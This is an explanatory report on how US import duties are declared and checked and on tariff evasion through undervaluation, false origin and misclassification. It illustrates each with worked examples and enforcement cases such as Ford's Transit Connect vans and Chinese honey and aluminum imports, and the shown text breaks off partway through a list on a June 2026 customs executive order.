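# AI Assistance in Tariff Evasion and Its Detection

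## How an import duty is declared, calculated and checked

An import duty, or tariff, is a tax that a country charges on goods coming in from abroad. Most duties are a percentage of the goods' value, and the rate depends on what the goods are and which country made them. The importer declares the value, the type of goods and the country of origin. Tariff evasion means stating at least one of these falsely to pay less duty. The same kind of false papers can also be used to evade sanctions.

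An AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose model that answers questions, drafts documents and can carry out tasks with tools, can do much of the paperwork of importing, whether honest or fraudulent. Customs authorities also use AI to look for false declarations. A White House report of August 2026 describes plans for a "Detective Border" that would combine shipment data, routing histories and ownership records to identify suspect cargo. Both uses depend on the same few data fields, which an importer fills in when a shipment lands.

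### One shipment, from the port to the final bill

When goods enter the United States, the importer of record is legally responsible for the declaration and for the duty owed. More than 450,000 importers of record are active, according to the Trade Fraud Task Force's *A Resource Guide to Trade Fraud Enforcement* (2026), a handbook from the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Almost all of them file through one of about 14,500 licensed customs brokers, who may do customs business for others for pay. A broker can generally rely on what the client provides, but must speak up about any error it knows of or suspects.

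Hiring a broker does not relieve an importer of liability. In *United States v. Golden Ship Trading* (2001), the US Court of International Trade held that an importer who had relied on its exporter and its broker still had to take reasonable care that the entry was correct. That reasoning does not depend on whether a person or an AI system drafted the entry.

In the first filing, the broker asks US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for release, which is permission for the goods to leave the port and enter US commerce. The filing is electronic and includes a description of the goods, their manufacturer and their country of origin. CBP and any other agency that regulates the product (such as the Food and Drug Administration for food) check whether the goods may enter the country. Once the importer has presented the goods for examination, CBP has five working days to release or detain them.

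The money comes second. Within ten working days of release the importer or broker files an entry summary, which holds the three facts that set the duty:

- The tariff code is the number that classifies the good. Its first six digits come from the Harmonized System (HS), which countries share worldwide, and the US schedule (HTS) extends them to ten.
- The country of origin is where a good was wholly made or, if several countries had a hand in it, where it last underwent substantial transformation: processing that yields a new article with a different name, character or use. It need not be the country that shipped the good.
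- The customs value is the declared value to which a percentage duty applies, normally the price paid or payable.

The filer computes the duty line by line, certifies under oath that the statements are true, and pays the estimated amount. Under a bond, a surety company covers the bill if the importer fails to pay. The bond matters most when the importer is abroad. US law lets a foreign company act as importer of record, and a former CBP enforcement official told Rogelberg (2026), in *If your tariff was 0%, there's no need to commit fraud*, that the government has little hold over foreign owners with no US assets. A June 2026 executive order therefore restricted foreign importers' use of continuous bonds.

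The last step is liquidation, the final computation of duty on the entry. If CBP disagrees with the importer's code or value, it can issue a notice and collect the difference. If it does nothing for a year, the entry liquidates by default at the rate the importer claimed.

If nobody questions a shipment, the importer's own calculation of the duty becomes the official one. It is hard to see how else the system could run. Americans imported $3.4 trillion of goods in 2025, and even opening every box would not be enough to check the declarations. A customs officer can often tell from the goods whether a tariff code is plausible, but the price is in a contract and the place of manufacture is in a factory's records, and both are usually overseas. Rather than inspect everything, CBP practices risk targeting, using rules or a computed score to choose which shipments to examine, and leaves the rest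 to audits after release. The Task Force acknowledges that a fraudulent entry may still be released because the first screening relies on data from the importer.

It is harder to say how much the later checks recover. According to the White House, shipments with discrepancies found after release rose from 93,744 in the 526 days before the January 2025 inauguration to 323,677 in the 526 days after it, and the associated assessments rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. Tariffs, enforcement effort and probably evasion all increased over that period, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

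### A worked example

Suppose the container holds goods worth $100,000. Their tariff code carries a general duty of 3%, and their country of origin adds another 25%, as it has for Brazilian goods since July 2026. The duty is the customs value times the sum of the rates, or $28,000. Misstating the value, tariff code or country of origin changes this amount, and the tariff gap is the difference between the duty owed and the duty calculated from the false declaration.

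| What the importer declares | Customs value | Rate | Duty | Tariff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $100,000 | 3% + 25% | $28,000 | none |
| Half the value | $50,000 | 3% + 25% | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| A false origin | $100,000 | 3% | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| A tariff code outside both duties | $100,000 | 0% | $0 | $28,000 |

In the trade, declaring a value below the true one is called undervaluation, giving a false country of origin is origin laundering, and declaring a tariff code that does not fit the goods is misclassification. Each has its own legal tests and resembles a different lawful practice.

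A change in the tariff schedule affects the three kinds of false declaration differently. Without the 25% duty, halving the declared value would save only $1,500, and a false origin would save nothing, because it saves money only where countries face different rates. Misclassification depends on neighboring codes in the schedule having very different duties. If a government taxed every product from every country at one flat rate, an evader would have little to lie about except the price. The United States has instead moved toward rates that vary more by product and country.

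### Which tariffs apply in December 2026

US duties are cumulative, so the same good can be subject to the general duty, a duty aimed at its country, a national-security duty on its product type, and antidumping and countervailing duties. These last two are extra duties on named products from named countries, meant to offset unfairly low prices or subsidies, and they can be far larger than the others. The White House cites antidumping rates of up to 336.69% on quartz surface products from China, which would add $336,690 in duty on a $100,000 shipment. Antidumping and countervailing duties may not be apparent from code, origin and value alone, and the importer has to know that they apply and declare them.

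Until February 2026, the broadest layer of duties was the 10% to 50% that President Trump had imposed on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down on February 20, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. A temporary 10% tariff under another statute, Section 122, replaced them from February 24 to July 24. On the day it expired, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) imposed duties of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies, on the ground that they fail to keep out goods made with forced labor. Those economies supply 99.4% of US imports, according to EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026). China is not among the 17 economies listed at 10% in PMMI's *USTR Imposes Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026), so its rate is 12.5%.

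The table uses the September 2 version of the tariff tracker that York and Durante keep for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. It adds the older layers of tariffs that the tracker leaves out.

| Legal basis | What it covers | Rate | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General schedule (HTS) | All goods, by tariff code | Varies, often low or zero | Long-standing |
| Section 301, China | Listed Chinese goods | Varies by list | July 2018 |
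| Section 301, forced labor | Most goods from 60 economies | 10% or 12.5% | July 24, 2026 |
| Section 301, Brazil | Most Brazilian goods | 25% | July 22, 2026 |
| Section 232 (national security) | Steel, aluminum, copper | 50%, lower for some | March 2025 |
| Section 232 | Cars and heavy trucks; buses | 25%; 10% | From April 2025 |
| Section 232 | Furniture; lumber | 25%; 10% | October 2025 |
| Section 232 | Patented drugs | 100%, much lower for some | July 31, 2026 |
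| Section 232 | Drones | 100% or 25% | September 2026, some later |
| Section 232 | Polysilicon | 15%, or 10% for the UK | December 4, 2026 |
| Section 201 (import surges) | Quartz surface products | 25%, falling yearly | August 15, 2026 |
| Section 338 | Some Canadian goods | 50% | August 22, 2026, after a delay |
| Antidumping and countervailing orders | Named products from named countries | Can exceed 100% | Order by order |

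York and Durante estimate that the forced-labor duties affect about $954 billion of imports a year, a little over a quarter of the total, even though the duties look nearly universal. Exemptions account for much of the difference. Because certain products are exempt, for a great many shipments the tariff code determines whether the duties apply.

On November 25 USTR proposed another round of duties, at rates from 15% to 35%, over excess factory capacity. USTR's *Section 301* (2026) page has notices for 14 economies, including China, the European Union, Japan and Vietnam. With a hearing set for January 25, the duties are unlikely to start before February or March, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). York expects the round to raise the average US tariff from about 12% to above 14%, according to Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes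 for Dozens of Countries* (2026). Rainey adds that the round should exclude steel and aluminum, which have their own duties.

### Why nobody agrees on the average for China

The White House report of August 2026 puts the average US tariff on Chinese goods "near 50 percent". Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated July 13, 2026)* (2026) puts it at 23.4% for May. The first figure is about twice the second, and this rate is used directly in estimates of what evasion costs.

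Most of the gap probably comes from how the two rates are defined. The Penn Wharton figure is a collected rate, the customs duties charged divided by the value of the goods imported. The White House gives a round figure without showing its calculation, but it resembles a statutory rate, the sum of all the duties that could apply. The two kinds of average differ because buyers purchase less of what is taxed. If two Chinese products each sell $100 a year in the United States, one taxed at 50% and one exempt, the average rate is 25%. If sales of the taxed product then fall to $20, the collected rate is $10 on $120 of imports, or about 8%, though no tariff has changed. For US imports as a whole, York and Durante find a statutory rate of 11.7% and a collected rate of 7.2%.

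In November 2025 President Trump cited a 47% tariff rate on Chinese goods, while investingLive's *Yale study finds TACO gap* (2025) reported an effective rate of 17.8%, attributed to Yale's Budget Lab, and explained the 47% as a sum of statutory rates. The 17.8% figure deserves some suspicion, because investingLive got it from a commentator's post and Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated February 3, 2026)* (2026) measured 34.7% for the same month.

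The White House figure of near 50% in August 2026 looks too high for a typical Chinese shipment, though it is not impossible as an average, since metals and goods under antidumping orders pull any average upward. The collected rate fell from 34.7% to 23.4% between November and May, largely because the Supreme Court had removed the IEEPA duties, yet the White House figure is oddly close to the 47% that Trump cited before the ruling. It is also hard to reconcile with the November proposal, under which another 20 points would bring only some Chinese goods to a total of 45%.

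The collected rate can also miss evasion because it is based on what importers declare. Undervaluation reduces the duty and the recorded value together, leaving the rate unchanged. Origin laundering removes the goods from China's figures entirely. Neither average is much use to someone deciding whether to lie about a particular product, because the decision depends on the combined duties on that product's tariff code.

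### Avoidance and evasion

Higher tariffs make importers look for ways to pay less, and many of those ways are legal. An importer can buy from a different country, redesign a product so that it truly falls under a lower-taxed code, bring orders forward before a rate rises, or claim an exemption that the goods qualify for. These are forms of tariff avoidance, in which the importer changes the facts, or chooses among them, and reports them truthfully. In tariff evasion, the importer misreports the facts instead of changing them. The Task Force makes the same distinction, calling candor the principle on which the trade system relies and saying that trade violations usually begin with a lie.

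Trade statistics make it hard to tell legal tariff avoidance from illegal evasion. Goods from Canada and Mexico can enter free of many tariffs if they meet the origin rules of the three countries' trade agreement, the USMCA. By May 2026 importers were claiming that exemption for 83.8% of the value of such goods, a share that has risen sharply since early 2025. Penn Wharton Budget Model attributes the rise to importers using the rules aggressively, which would be avoidance, and many companies surely had qualifying goods but had not done the paperwork while tariffs were low. The White House describes the same exemption as a route for falsely labeled Chinese goods. These explanations can both be true, and the rising share doesn't show how much each contributes. Penn Wharton also estimates that the government missed $57.9 billion in duty between January 2025 and May 2026 because importers bought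 earlier or bought differently. That estimate can't fully separate avoidance from evasion either, because a false origin appears in customs data as a change of supplier.

Honest mistakes fall between the two. US tariff policy has changed more than 50 times since January 2025, so some wrong declarations come from people who did their best, and the law requires only reasonable care from them.

### What a false declaration can cost

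CBP handles most cases itself under Section 592 of the Tariff Act (19 U.S.C. § 1592). The section prohibits importing goods by means of a materially false statement or act, or a material omission, even if the government loses no revenue. CBP can recover the unpaid duty and add a penalty that depends on whether the importer's fault was negligence, gross negligence or fraud. An importer who never checked its supplier's tariff code may be negligent, one who dismissed its broker's written doubts may be grossly negligent, and one who knew the code was wrong has committed fraud. Before demanding a penalty, CBP normally sends the importer a notice inviting it to present contrary evidence. If the case is litigated, the Justice Department takes it to the Court of International Trade.

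The False Claims Act increases the liability of anyone who knowingly avoids paying money owed to the government, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Damages are triple the loss, so the $25,000 left unpaid through the false origin in the worked example becomes $75,000 before further penalties. The act also covers people other than the importer who knowingly cause the violation. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A competitor or disgruntled employee may know where the goods came from when CBP at the port does not.

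Criminal charges require proof of a guilty state of mind. CBP has no criminal investigators, so it works with Homeland Security Investigations and other agencies, which refer cases to the Justice Department. Entering goods under a false classification or with a false invoice carries up to two years in prison. The smuggling statute, Section 545 of the federal criminal code, covers passing fraudulent papers through customs and carries up to 20 years in prison and forfeiture of the goods. It also applies to people who later buy or sell the goods knowing they were imported illegally. Prosecutors can add conspiracy charges, and money laundering charges if the proceeds move in transactions above $10,000.

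The same false invoice can in principle support all of these remedies. In one Illinois case, prosecutors brought a 44-count indictment against a parent company, its affiliates and several individuals for avoiding nearly $80 million in duties on more than 600 shipments of honey between 2002 and 2009. The government also took 2,441 drums of the honey.

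## Misclassification and lawful tariff engineering

Misclassification means declaring the wrong tariff code, whether through carelessness, on purpose, or by reading the schedule in a way that a court later rejects. These cases look the same on the entry summary, which shows only the code. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how goods are classified and how far an importer may go in designing a product to get a better code.

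### How a good gets its code

The first four digits of a tariff code are the heading, a broad category such as "motor vehicles for the transport of goods", and the later digits are subheadings that divide it. Anyone who picks a code, whether an employee, a broker or an AI assistant, should follow the six General Rules of Interpretation. The rules apply in numerical order, as the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in customs cases, explained in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). Once one rule gives an answer, the later ones do not apply.

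1. Read the words of the headings, together with the legal notes to the schedule's sections and chapters.
2. Treat an unfinished or unassembled good as the finished one if it already has that good's essential character. A heading for a material also takes in mixtures of it with other materials.
3. If two headings still fit, take the more specific. Failing that, go by the component that gives the good its essential character, and as a last resort take the heading that comes later in the schedule.
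4. If no heading fits, use the one for the most similar goods.
5. Put fitted cases and ordinary packing under the same code as the goods inside.
6. Repeat the exercise among the subheadings of the chosen heading, comparing only subheadings at the same level.

The legal notes bind importers and can override the classification that seems obvious. A roller bearing made for a car, for example, goes under the heading for bearings rather than car parts, because a note excludes ball and roller bearings from "parts" of vehicles. That note was at issue in the Court of International Trade's *United States v. Wanxiang America Corporation* (2023), a dispute over Chinese auto components. Where the notes don't define a term, courts use its ordinary commercial meaning and consult dictionaries and the Harmonized System's Explanatory Notes, which are persuasive but not binding.

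An importer who is still unsure can describe the product to CBP and ask for a binding ruling, a letter that assigns a code and gives reasons. The importer can ask CBP to reconsider the ruling, or take the matter to court after paying the duty. But a 1993 Senate report treated ignoring a binding ruling as a failure of reasonable care.

### Tariff engineering and its limit

Tariff engineering, a lawful form of tariff avoidance, means designing a good so that it truly falls under a lower-duty code. CBP accepts that an importer may "fashion merchandise to obtain the lowest rate of duty", the words the judge used to define the practice in the Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017). The test is whether the good, in its condition at the border, is what the code describes. Wanting to pay less duty is legal, but disguising a good so that it only appears to fit the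 code is an offense.

In a 1998 case, an importer wanted a code for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tires and had shipped its bicycles with narrow ones. The Federal Circuit held that their appearance was not enough, because a tire is only one feature of a bicycle and the code required a design unsuited to wide tires. The importer's stated intention could not change the result.

Intentions are harder to ignore when the heading itself refers to purpose, and this is where Ford got into trouble.

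### Ford's rear seats

In the 1960s the United States answered a European duty on American chicken with a 25% duty on trucks. The truck duty was still in force in 2009, when Ford began importing Transit Connect vans from Turkey. The duty on passenger vehicles was 2.5%, so the duty on a $20,000 van would be $500 if it was classified as a passenger vehicle and $5,000 if it was classified as a truck.

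Customers ordered the disputed vans as cargo vans, but Ford shipped them with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, a contractor removed the seats and bolted a steel panel over the footwell. Removing the second row took less than a minute. CBP began investigating in 2012 and decided on a 25% duty. Ford sued over a single shipment that landed in Baltimore in December 2011.

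Ford won in 2017 at the Court of International Trade. Judge Mark Barnett considered the vans in their condition at import, when they had the chassis of the Ford Focus, a belt for every seat, child locks, carpeted footwells and a rear seat that was cheap but still a seat. He held that what Ford did with the rear seat afterwards was immaterial and that the arrangement was legitimate tariff engineering.

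The Federal Circuit reversed him in June 2019. The passenger heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Designed means intended, the judges reasoned, so Barnett should have considered what Ford intended the vans for. Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a trade lawyer's commentary, identifies this reading as the decisive moment. The structure of the vans still favored Ford. The evidence of purpose did not:

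- Before anyone ordered or built these vans, Ford had signed a contract for the removal of every second-row seat.
- A Ford document recorded that the seats would be scrapped and never used.
- Ford had stripped the seats of headrests, comfort wires and the folding lock, and had not tested them on consumers.
- A digit in each van's identification number marked it for conversion.

Ford's best argument rested on a 1912 Supreme Court decision confirming that officials must classify an article by examining it in the condition in which it arrives. The appeals judges answered that they were considering Ford's plans before import, which the word "designed" allowed. This is only partly convincing, because much of their discussion of use concerns what the contractor did at the port. Ford made this objection to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on June 29, 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's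 *Ford Motor Company v. United States*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) had warned in a brief that the decision invited arbitrary rulings by Customs. The worry is reasonable, but the decision is narrow. The judges called this one of the very limited circumstances in which intended use matters for a heading that names an article, so designers can still shape products to fit a heading that describes only a physical thing.

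In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle a customs case that covered hundreds of thousands of vehicles and partly concerned undervaluation, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. The case reaches back to April 2009, when the vans still had rear seats much like those in the passenger model, so the government must have objected to more than cheap seats. The settlement made no finding of liability, and Ford told reporters that it "strongly disagrees" with much of the government's account, according to The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

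The documents prove that Ford knew nobody would ride in those seats, but not that it knew the tariff code was wrong, and a specialist judge had thought the code was right. The appeals court called the seats a sham but did not decide the government's separate argument that they were an illegal "disguise or artifice".

### Pallets without buyers

Unlike Ford, which had customers for its vans, the California company Perfectus Aluminum had none for its pallets. Between July 2011 and June 2014, it and its affiliates avoided duties on more than 2.2 million aluminum extrusions from China, according to the Justice Department's *Perfectus Aluminum Inc. and Related Companies Agree to Pay $549.5M*. Extrusions are lengths of metal shaped by being pushed through a die. Chinese extrusions were subject to antidumping and countervailing duties, but some finished goods made from them were not. The companies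 imported the extrusions spot-welded into the shape of pallets and declared them as finished goods.

A tariff engineering defense failed here because Perfectus sold no pallets in those three years. The scheme resembled tariff engineering on paper, since a manufacturer may turn dutiable metal into a different product and a pallet is a real product. In August 2021 a California jury convicted the companies of conspiracy, among other charges, so the evidence of knowledge met a criminal standard of proof that was never applied in Ford's case.

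The civil case took longer. Whistleblowers had begun suing in 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Perfectus Aluminum and Related Companies Agree to Pay More than $500 Million* (2026), and one of them was the Aluminum Extruders Council, a trade body with an interest in the outcome. The companies settled in May 2026 for $549.5 million. Global Relay's *Aluminum company to pay $549.5m in FCA duty evasion case* puts the duties at more than $3 billion on $880 million of metal. On those figures, the settlement is less than a fifth of the duties the companies allegedly evaded. A whistleblower's lawyer, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *$549.5 Million FCA Settlement Resolves Customs Fraud and Duty Evasion Allegations* (2026), called it ten times larger than any other customs fraud settlement. That can be true only if the comparison excludes Ford's $365 million settlement, which came under the Tariff Act.

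Perfectus lied about more than a tariff code, because antidumping orders define the products they cover by written description. It passed off raw material as a finished good, which is the reverse of a common form of misclassification listed by the Trade Fraud Task Force, describing finished goods as "parts".

### Honey declared as syrup

Importers of Chinese honey evaded antidumping duties by declaring it as other products, without altering it. The duties had reached 221% of the honey's value, and the government later charged $2.63 per kilogram. Hung Yi Lin, a California broker who acted as US agent for at least 12 importers controlled by Chinese honey producers, had hundreds of containers of honey declared as sugars, syrups and apple juice concentrate. The honey had a declared value of nearly $11.5 million and avoided $39.2 million in duties and fees, according to ICE's *California honey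 broker sentenced in Illinois to 3 years in prison*. Lin pleaded guilty, so there is little dispute that she acted knowingly.

When defendants have not confessed, what happens to the goods after clearance can be equally strong evidence of intent. In Florida, prosecutors charged three people with importing honey as rice fructose. After the containers cleared customs, a warehouse washed off the markings and relabeled the drums "amber honey", according to ICE's *3 arrested in Jacksonville honey dumping scheme*. The indictment also described instructions to warehouse staff about the labels, according to Food Safety News' *Mislabeled Chinese Honey Leads to Criminal Busts* (2011). These were unproven charges, but an importer who honestly mistook the honey for syrup would have sold it as syrup.

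### Is a wheel hub a bearing or a car part?

A wheel hub assembly attaches a wheel to a car. It turns on internal bearings, and some versions carry parts of the anti-lock braking system. Because it does more than one job, people can disagree in good faith about what to call it, and the answer greatly affects the duty owed. The duty on car parts from China was 2.5% in the years at issue. Tapered roller bearings from China had been under an antidumping order since 1987, with a country-wide rate of 92.84%. On $100,000 of hubs, the order would add $92,840.

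The honest way to dispute a classification is to do so openly. In January 2007, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) issued a ruling that put Blackstone OTR's hubs for lifting platforms in a subheading for housed bearings. The company disagreed and asked for reconsideration, which was not a violation, but CBP arrived at the same code in *HQ H017651* (2009).

Wanxiang America, the US arm of a Chinese auto parts group, declared its hubs as car parts from October 2007 to September 2012 and left out the antidumping case number. The government sued for more than $97 million in duties and penalties. Wanxiang conceded that the antidumping order covers hubs but argued that importers had no fair notice at the time. The argument has some merit. The Commerce Department's *Tapered Roller Bearings from the People's Republic of China* (2011), a ruling on whether the order covered another company's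 hubs, came out in the fourth year of the disputed imports. Most market participants also told the US International Trade Commission that hubs and bearings differ in form and use. However, the Commission found that the two share the same basic elements, and that the shared components account for most of a hub's value.

The government accused Wanxiang only of negligence over the hubs. It had a stronger case on universal joints, the couplings that let a drive shaft bend. On July 1, 2009, CBP notified the company that it had used the wrong code for some of the joint parts, and the complaint alleges that Wanxiang kept using wrong codes for three more years. The government alleged negligence for imports before the notice and gross negligence for those after it.

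Wanxiang asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a tariff code is a legal opinion and so cannot be a false statement. Judge Gary Katzmann refused in August 2023. He explained that an importer who declares a code makes one claim about what the words of the tariff schedule mean and another about whether the goods fit them. If either claim is wrong, the declaration is false, even if the importer described the goods accurately. Reasonable disagreement matters at the next step, when a court decides whether the importer was at fault. The 1993 Senate report protects an honest professional disagreement on a technical matter unless it has no reasonable basis. Its example of an unreasonable position is entering snow skis as water skis.

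Wanxiang settled in December 2025 for over $53 million without admitting wrongdoing (Shepardson, 2025). According to the Justice Department's *United States Settles Suit for Misclassification of Chinese Automotive Components*, Wanxiang had known of the antidumping order. The Trade Fraud Task Force more strongly summarizes the allegation as "knowingly" using incorrect codes. That wording deserves caution because knowing that an order on bearings exists is different from knowing that it covers wheel hubs, and the government never charged Wanxiang with fraud in this suit.

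### When two codes both look right

A wrong code is at least suspicious when a product fits only one heading, but when it plausibly fits two, an honest importer and a dishonest one may enter the same code. Telling them apart then requires evidence from outside the form, such as a contract, a warning letter or a second set of labels.

Penalties vary widely with the importer's degree of fault, so misjudging it can cost the importer or the government a lot of money. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Three Penalties, One Set of Entries* describes a complaint over 253 entries of tires in which the government pleaded the same conduct at all three levels of fault. It sought about $16.9 million for fraud, $1.6 million for gross negligence and $808,000 for negligence. The importer had changed the declared code each time CBP questioned it. That pattern could come from confusion about a crowded part of the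 schedule, or from a search for any low-duty code that CBP would accept. Correcting a mistake can also help an importer. In a case against Rago, the Court of International Trade found a material filing error on a single entry negligent but not grossly negligent, and took into account that the company had corrected it.

The burden of proof favors the lower charge in doubtful cases. For negligence, the government need only show that a material statement was false, and the importer must then prove that it took reasonable care. For gross negligence, the government must also prove the fault, and for fraud it must do so by clear and convincing evidence. Some deliberate misclassification is therefore probably recorded as carelessness, while some importers who made a defensible choice pay to settle a claim they might have beaten. A binding ruling would remove much of the doubt in advance, but it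 would also put the importer on notice, so importers who profit from the doubt have a reason not to ask for one.

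## Undervaluation and lawful pricing

Undervaluation is harder to catch by inspection than misclassification because examining the goods does not show what the buyer paid. It is also easy to confuse with legitimate pricing, because customs value is normally a sale price rather than an appraisal, and goods sold twice on their way to the United States have two prices.

### The price paid, and what to add to it

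Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) share a valuation agreement, which the United States and the European Union have written into their laws. Its main rule is to value goods at their transaction value, the price the buyer actually paid or agreed to pay when the goods were sold for export to the importing country. An importer who gets a real bargain owes duty on the bargain price, even if competitors pay twice as much.

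The invoice is not always the whole price. Under the US statute, as the Court of International Trade quotes it, the importer must add certain costs that the invoice leaves out:

- packing costs that the buyer bears
- any selling commission that the buyer pays
- "assists", meaning things such as molds or designs that the buyer gives the producer free or cheaply
- royalties and license fees that the buyer must pay as a condition of the sale
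- any share of the proceeds from a later resale that goes back to the seller

Omitting a cost that the law requires in the customs value is undervaluation even if the invoice is accurate. Importers may exclude other costs from the US customs value, including international freight and insurance.

Sometimes there is no usable price, because nobody has sold the goods or because customs officials have good reason to disbelieve the invoice. CBP must then try a series of other methods in a fixed order, as the Federal Circuit's *VWP of America, Inc. v. United States* (1999) explains:

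1. The price of identical goods exported to the United States at about the same time or, failing that, of similar goods.
2. Deductive value, which starts from the resale price in the United States and subtracts the costs and profit that arise after import.
3. Computed value, which adds up the producer's costs and profit. The importer may ask CBP to try this before deductive value.
4. A reasonable adaptation of one of the earlier methods.

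Even under the last method, EU rules forbid customs authorities to use minimum values, prices on the exporting country's home market, or arbitrary figures. An official who finds shirts declared at ten cents each therefore cannot just substitute a price that seems sensible. This restriction caused Britain a good deal of trouble, as described below.

### Sales within a corporate group

A parent company that sells to a subsidiary could in theory set whatever price produces the least duty. US law accepts a price between related companies if the circumstances of the sale show that the relationship did not influence it, or if it is close to a benchmark, such as what unrelated US buyers pay for the same goods. Income tax discourages underpricing, since a low import price leaves more profit to tax in the United States. That was probably a decent safeguard when most duties were 3%, but it is weaker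 when they are 28%.

### Which of two sales sets the value

If a factory sells to a middleman who sells to an American buyer, the importer may in some circumstances declare the factory's price. This is the first-sale rule, and the leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Nissho Iwai American Corp. v. United States* (1992). New York's transit authority agreed in 1982 to buy 325 subway cars at $844,500 each from a subsidiary of Nissho Iwai, a Japanese trading company. Nissho Iwai ordered the cars from Kawasaki Heavy Industries for about 80 million yen each, roughly $340,000 at the time. Customs used Kawasaki's price to value the first 120 cars but New York's price for the other 205, which came to about $500,000 a car after deductions.

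The trade court sided with Customs because New York's order had most directly caused the export. The appeals judges reversed. They held that when both sales meet the statute's definition, the factory's price sets the value, even though the government collects less. The goods must be clearly destined for the United States when the factory sells them, and the factory and the middleman must deal at arm's length, without non-market influences on the price. Kawasaki's cars met the first condition because it had built them for New York and could not have sold them to anyone else. Crowell & Moring's *Trouble for Importers on the First Sale Horizon* (2021) lists one more condition, that the sale be genuine.

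Nissho Iwai lost on a smaller point. It wanted to deduct a 2.5% commission it had paid its American subsidiary as a buying agent, but their contract stated that the subsidiary was not an agent for any purpose.

Courts later disagreed over the phrase about non-market influences. Meyer, a cookware importer, wanted its goods valued at the prices affiliated factories had charged affiliated distributors. In 2021 the U.S. Court of International Trade required Meyer to prove that those sales were free of non-market influences as well as at arm's length, which would have been very hard to do for goods made in China. The Federal Circuit rejected the extra requirement in 2022, and the trade court reconsidered the claim in *Slip Op. 23-13* (2023).

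### A first-sale example

Suppose the $100,000 container from the earlier example reached its American buyer through a middleman, who had paid the factory $60,000. The combined duty rate is still 28%.

| Basis of the declaration | Customs value | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| The middleman's price to the US buyer | $100,000 | $28,000 |
| The factory's price to the middleman | $60,000 | $16,800 |
| The factory's price, plus $10,000 of molds from the US buyer | $70,000 | $19,600 |

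The first-sale rule saves $11,200, and an importer who meets its conditions owes nothing more. But $60,000 would be a false value if the middleman existed only on paper and the American buyer dealt directly with the factory, because the only real sale would then be the one at $100,000. It would also be false if the factory had sold the goods into the middleman's general stock without a particular destination country, or if a common owner of the factory and the middleman had set the price at $60,000 when an independent middleman would have paid $80,000. An importer who claimed the factory's price but left out the molds would also be declaring a false value, and would underpay the tariff by $2,800.

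The entry summary doesn't show whether a first-sale claim is valid. The proof is in the factory's invoices and payment records, which an honest middleman may be reluctant to hand over because they reveal its markup. The Trade Fraud Task Force lists false first-sale claims among the ways to undervalue goods.

### Two invoices for one shipment

The simplest form of undervaluation is double invoicing, in which the supplier issues one invoice for the actual price and a lower one for customs. The importer still has to pay the difference by some other means, which leaves a payment trail that misclassification does not.

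Two New York importers of women's apparel, Dana Kay and Siouni & Zar, used double invoicing to underpay duties from about 2003 to 2012. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Settles Civil Fraud Lawsuit Against Clothing Importers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, they paid their overseas manufacturers in full but subtracted a flat fee per garment set before calculating the duty. They paid the subtracted amount on a second invoice, which they called a "debit note" and never showed to the government. They admitted this in 2014 and paid $10 million. A whistleblower had alerted the government to the scheme. Motives, another clothing importer, and its affiliated manufacturers later settled a double-invoicing suit for $13.375 million, according to the same office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Settles Civil Fraud Lawsuit Against Clothing Importer*.

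Hector Esquijerosa, who ran two truck-tire companies in Miami, combined false prices with false origins. Between September 2018 and January 2023, he and his co-conspirators shipped Chinese tires through countries including Canada and Malaysia and declared a false country of origin. They also made two sets of invoices for many shipments. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in December 2024, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Miami Importer Pleads Guilty to Scheme to Evade U.S. Tariffs* puts the lost revenue at more than $1.9 million. The false origin alone should have avoided the antidumping and countervailing duties on Chinese tires, so the false prices presumably reduced any remaining ordinary duty. The $1.9 million figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from the false prices and how much from the false origins.

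### Importers with nothing to collect

Unlike the apparel companies, many importers who undervalue goods have no business to protect and no money to pay with. The Task Force describes shell companies that act as importer of record, own almost nothing and dissolve soon after the goods arrive, leaving CBP with only a post office box and an empty bank account to pursue. In one case, a sales representative for an aluminum manufacturer pleaded guilty after setting up sham importers of this kind.

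Undervaluation especially suits a shell company because the fraud usually comes to light late, if at all, and the bond is weak protection. CBP has traditionally set a continuous bond, which covers all of an importer's entries for a year, at a tenth of the previous year's duties, with a minimum of $50,000. If an importer declares $5 million of goods a year as worth $1 million, at a 28% duty, it pays $280,000 and still owes $1.12 million. The bond is only $50,000, when it would have been $140,000 had the importer declared the true value each year.

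Undervaluation is also harder to detect when a foreign seller acts as its own importer, because the same company writes the invoice and makes the customs declaration. The bookkeeper who knows the real price works abroad and is less likely to call an American lawyer.

### Executive Order 14411

On June 3, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14411, *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), which aims to ensure that importers of record are correctly identified and accountable for what they owe. It explicitly targets shell companies and sham transactions. Morrison Foerster's *New Executive Order Signals Broad Customs Enforcement Overhaul* (2026) notes that the order does not itself change any legal standards. The order instructs the Department of Homeland Security to change them, mostly within 45 to 180 days.

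- Within 90 days, by September 1, the department was to stop reducing penalties below 50% of the amount first assessed and to end leniency for repeat offenders, according to PolicyRisk's *White House Tightens Customs Bond Requirements*.
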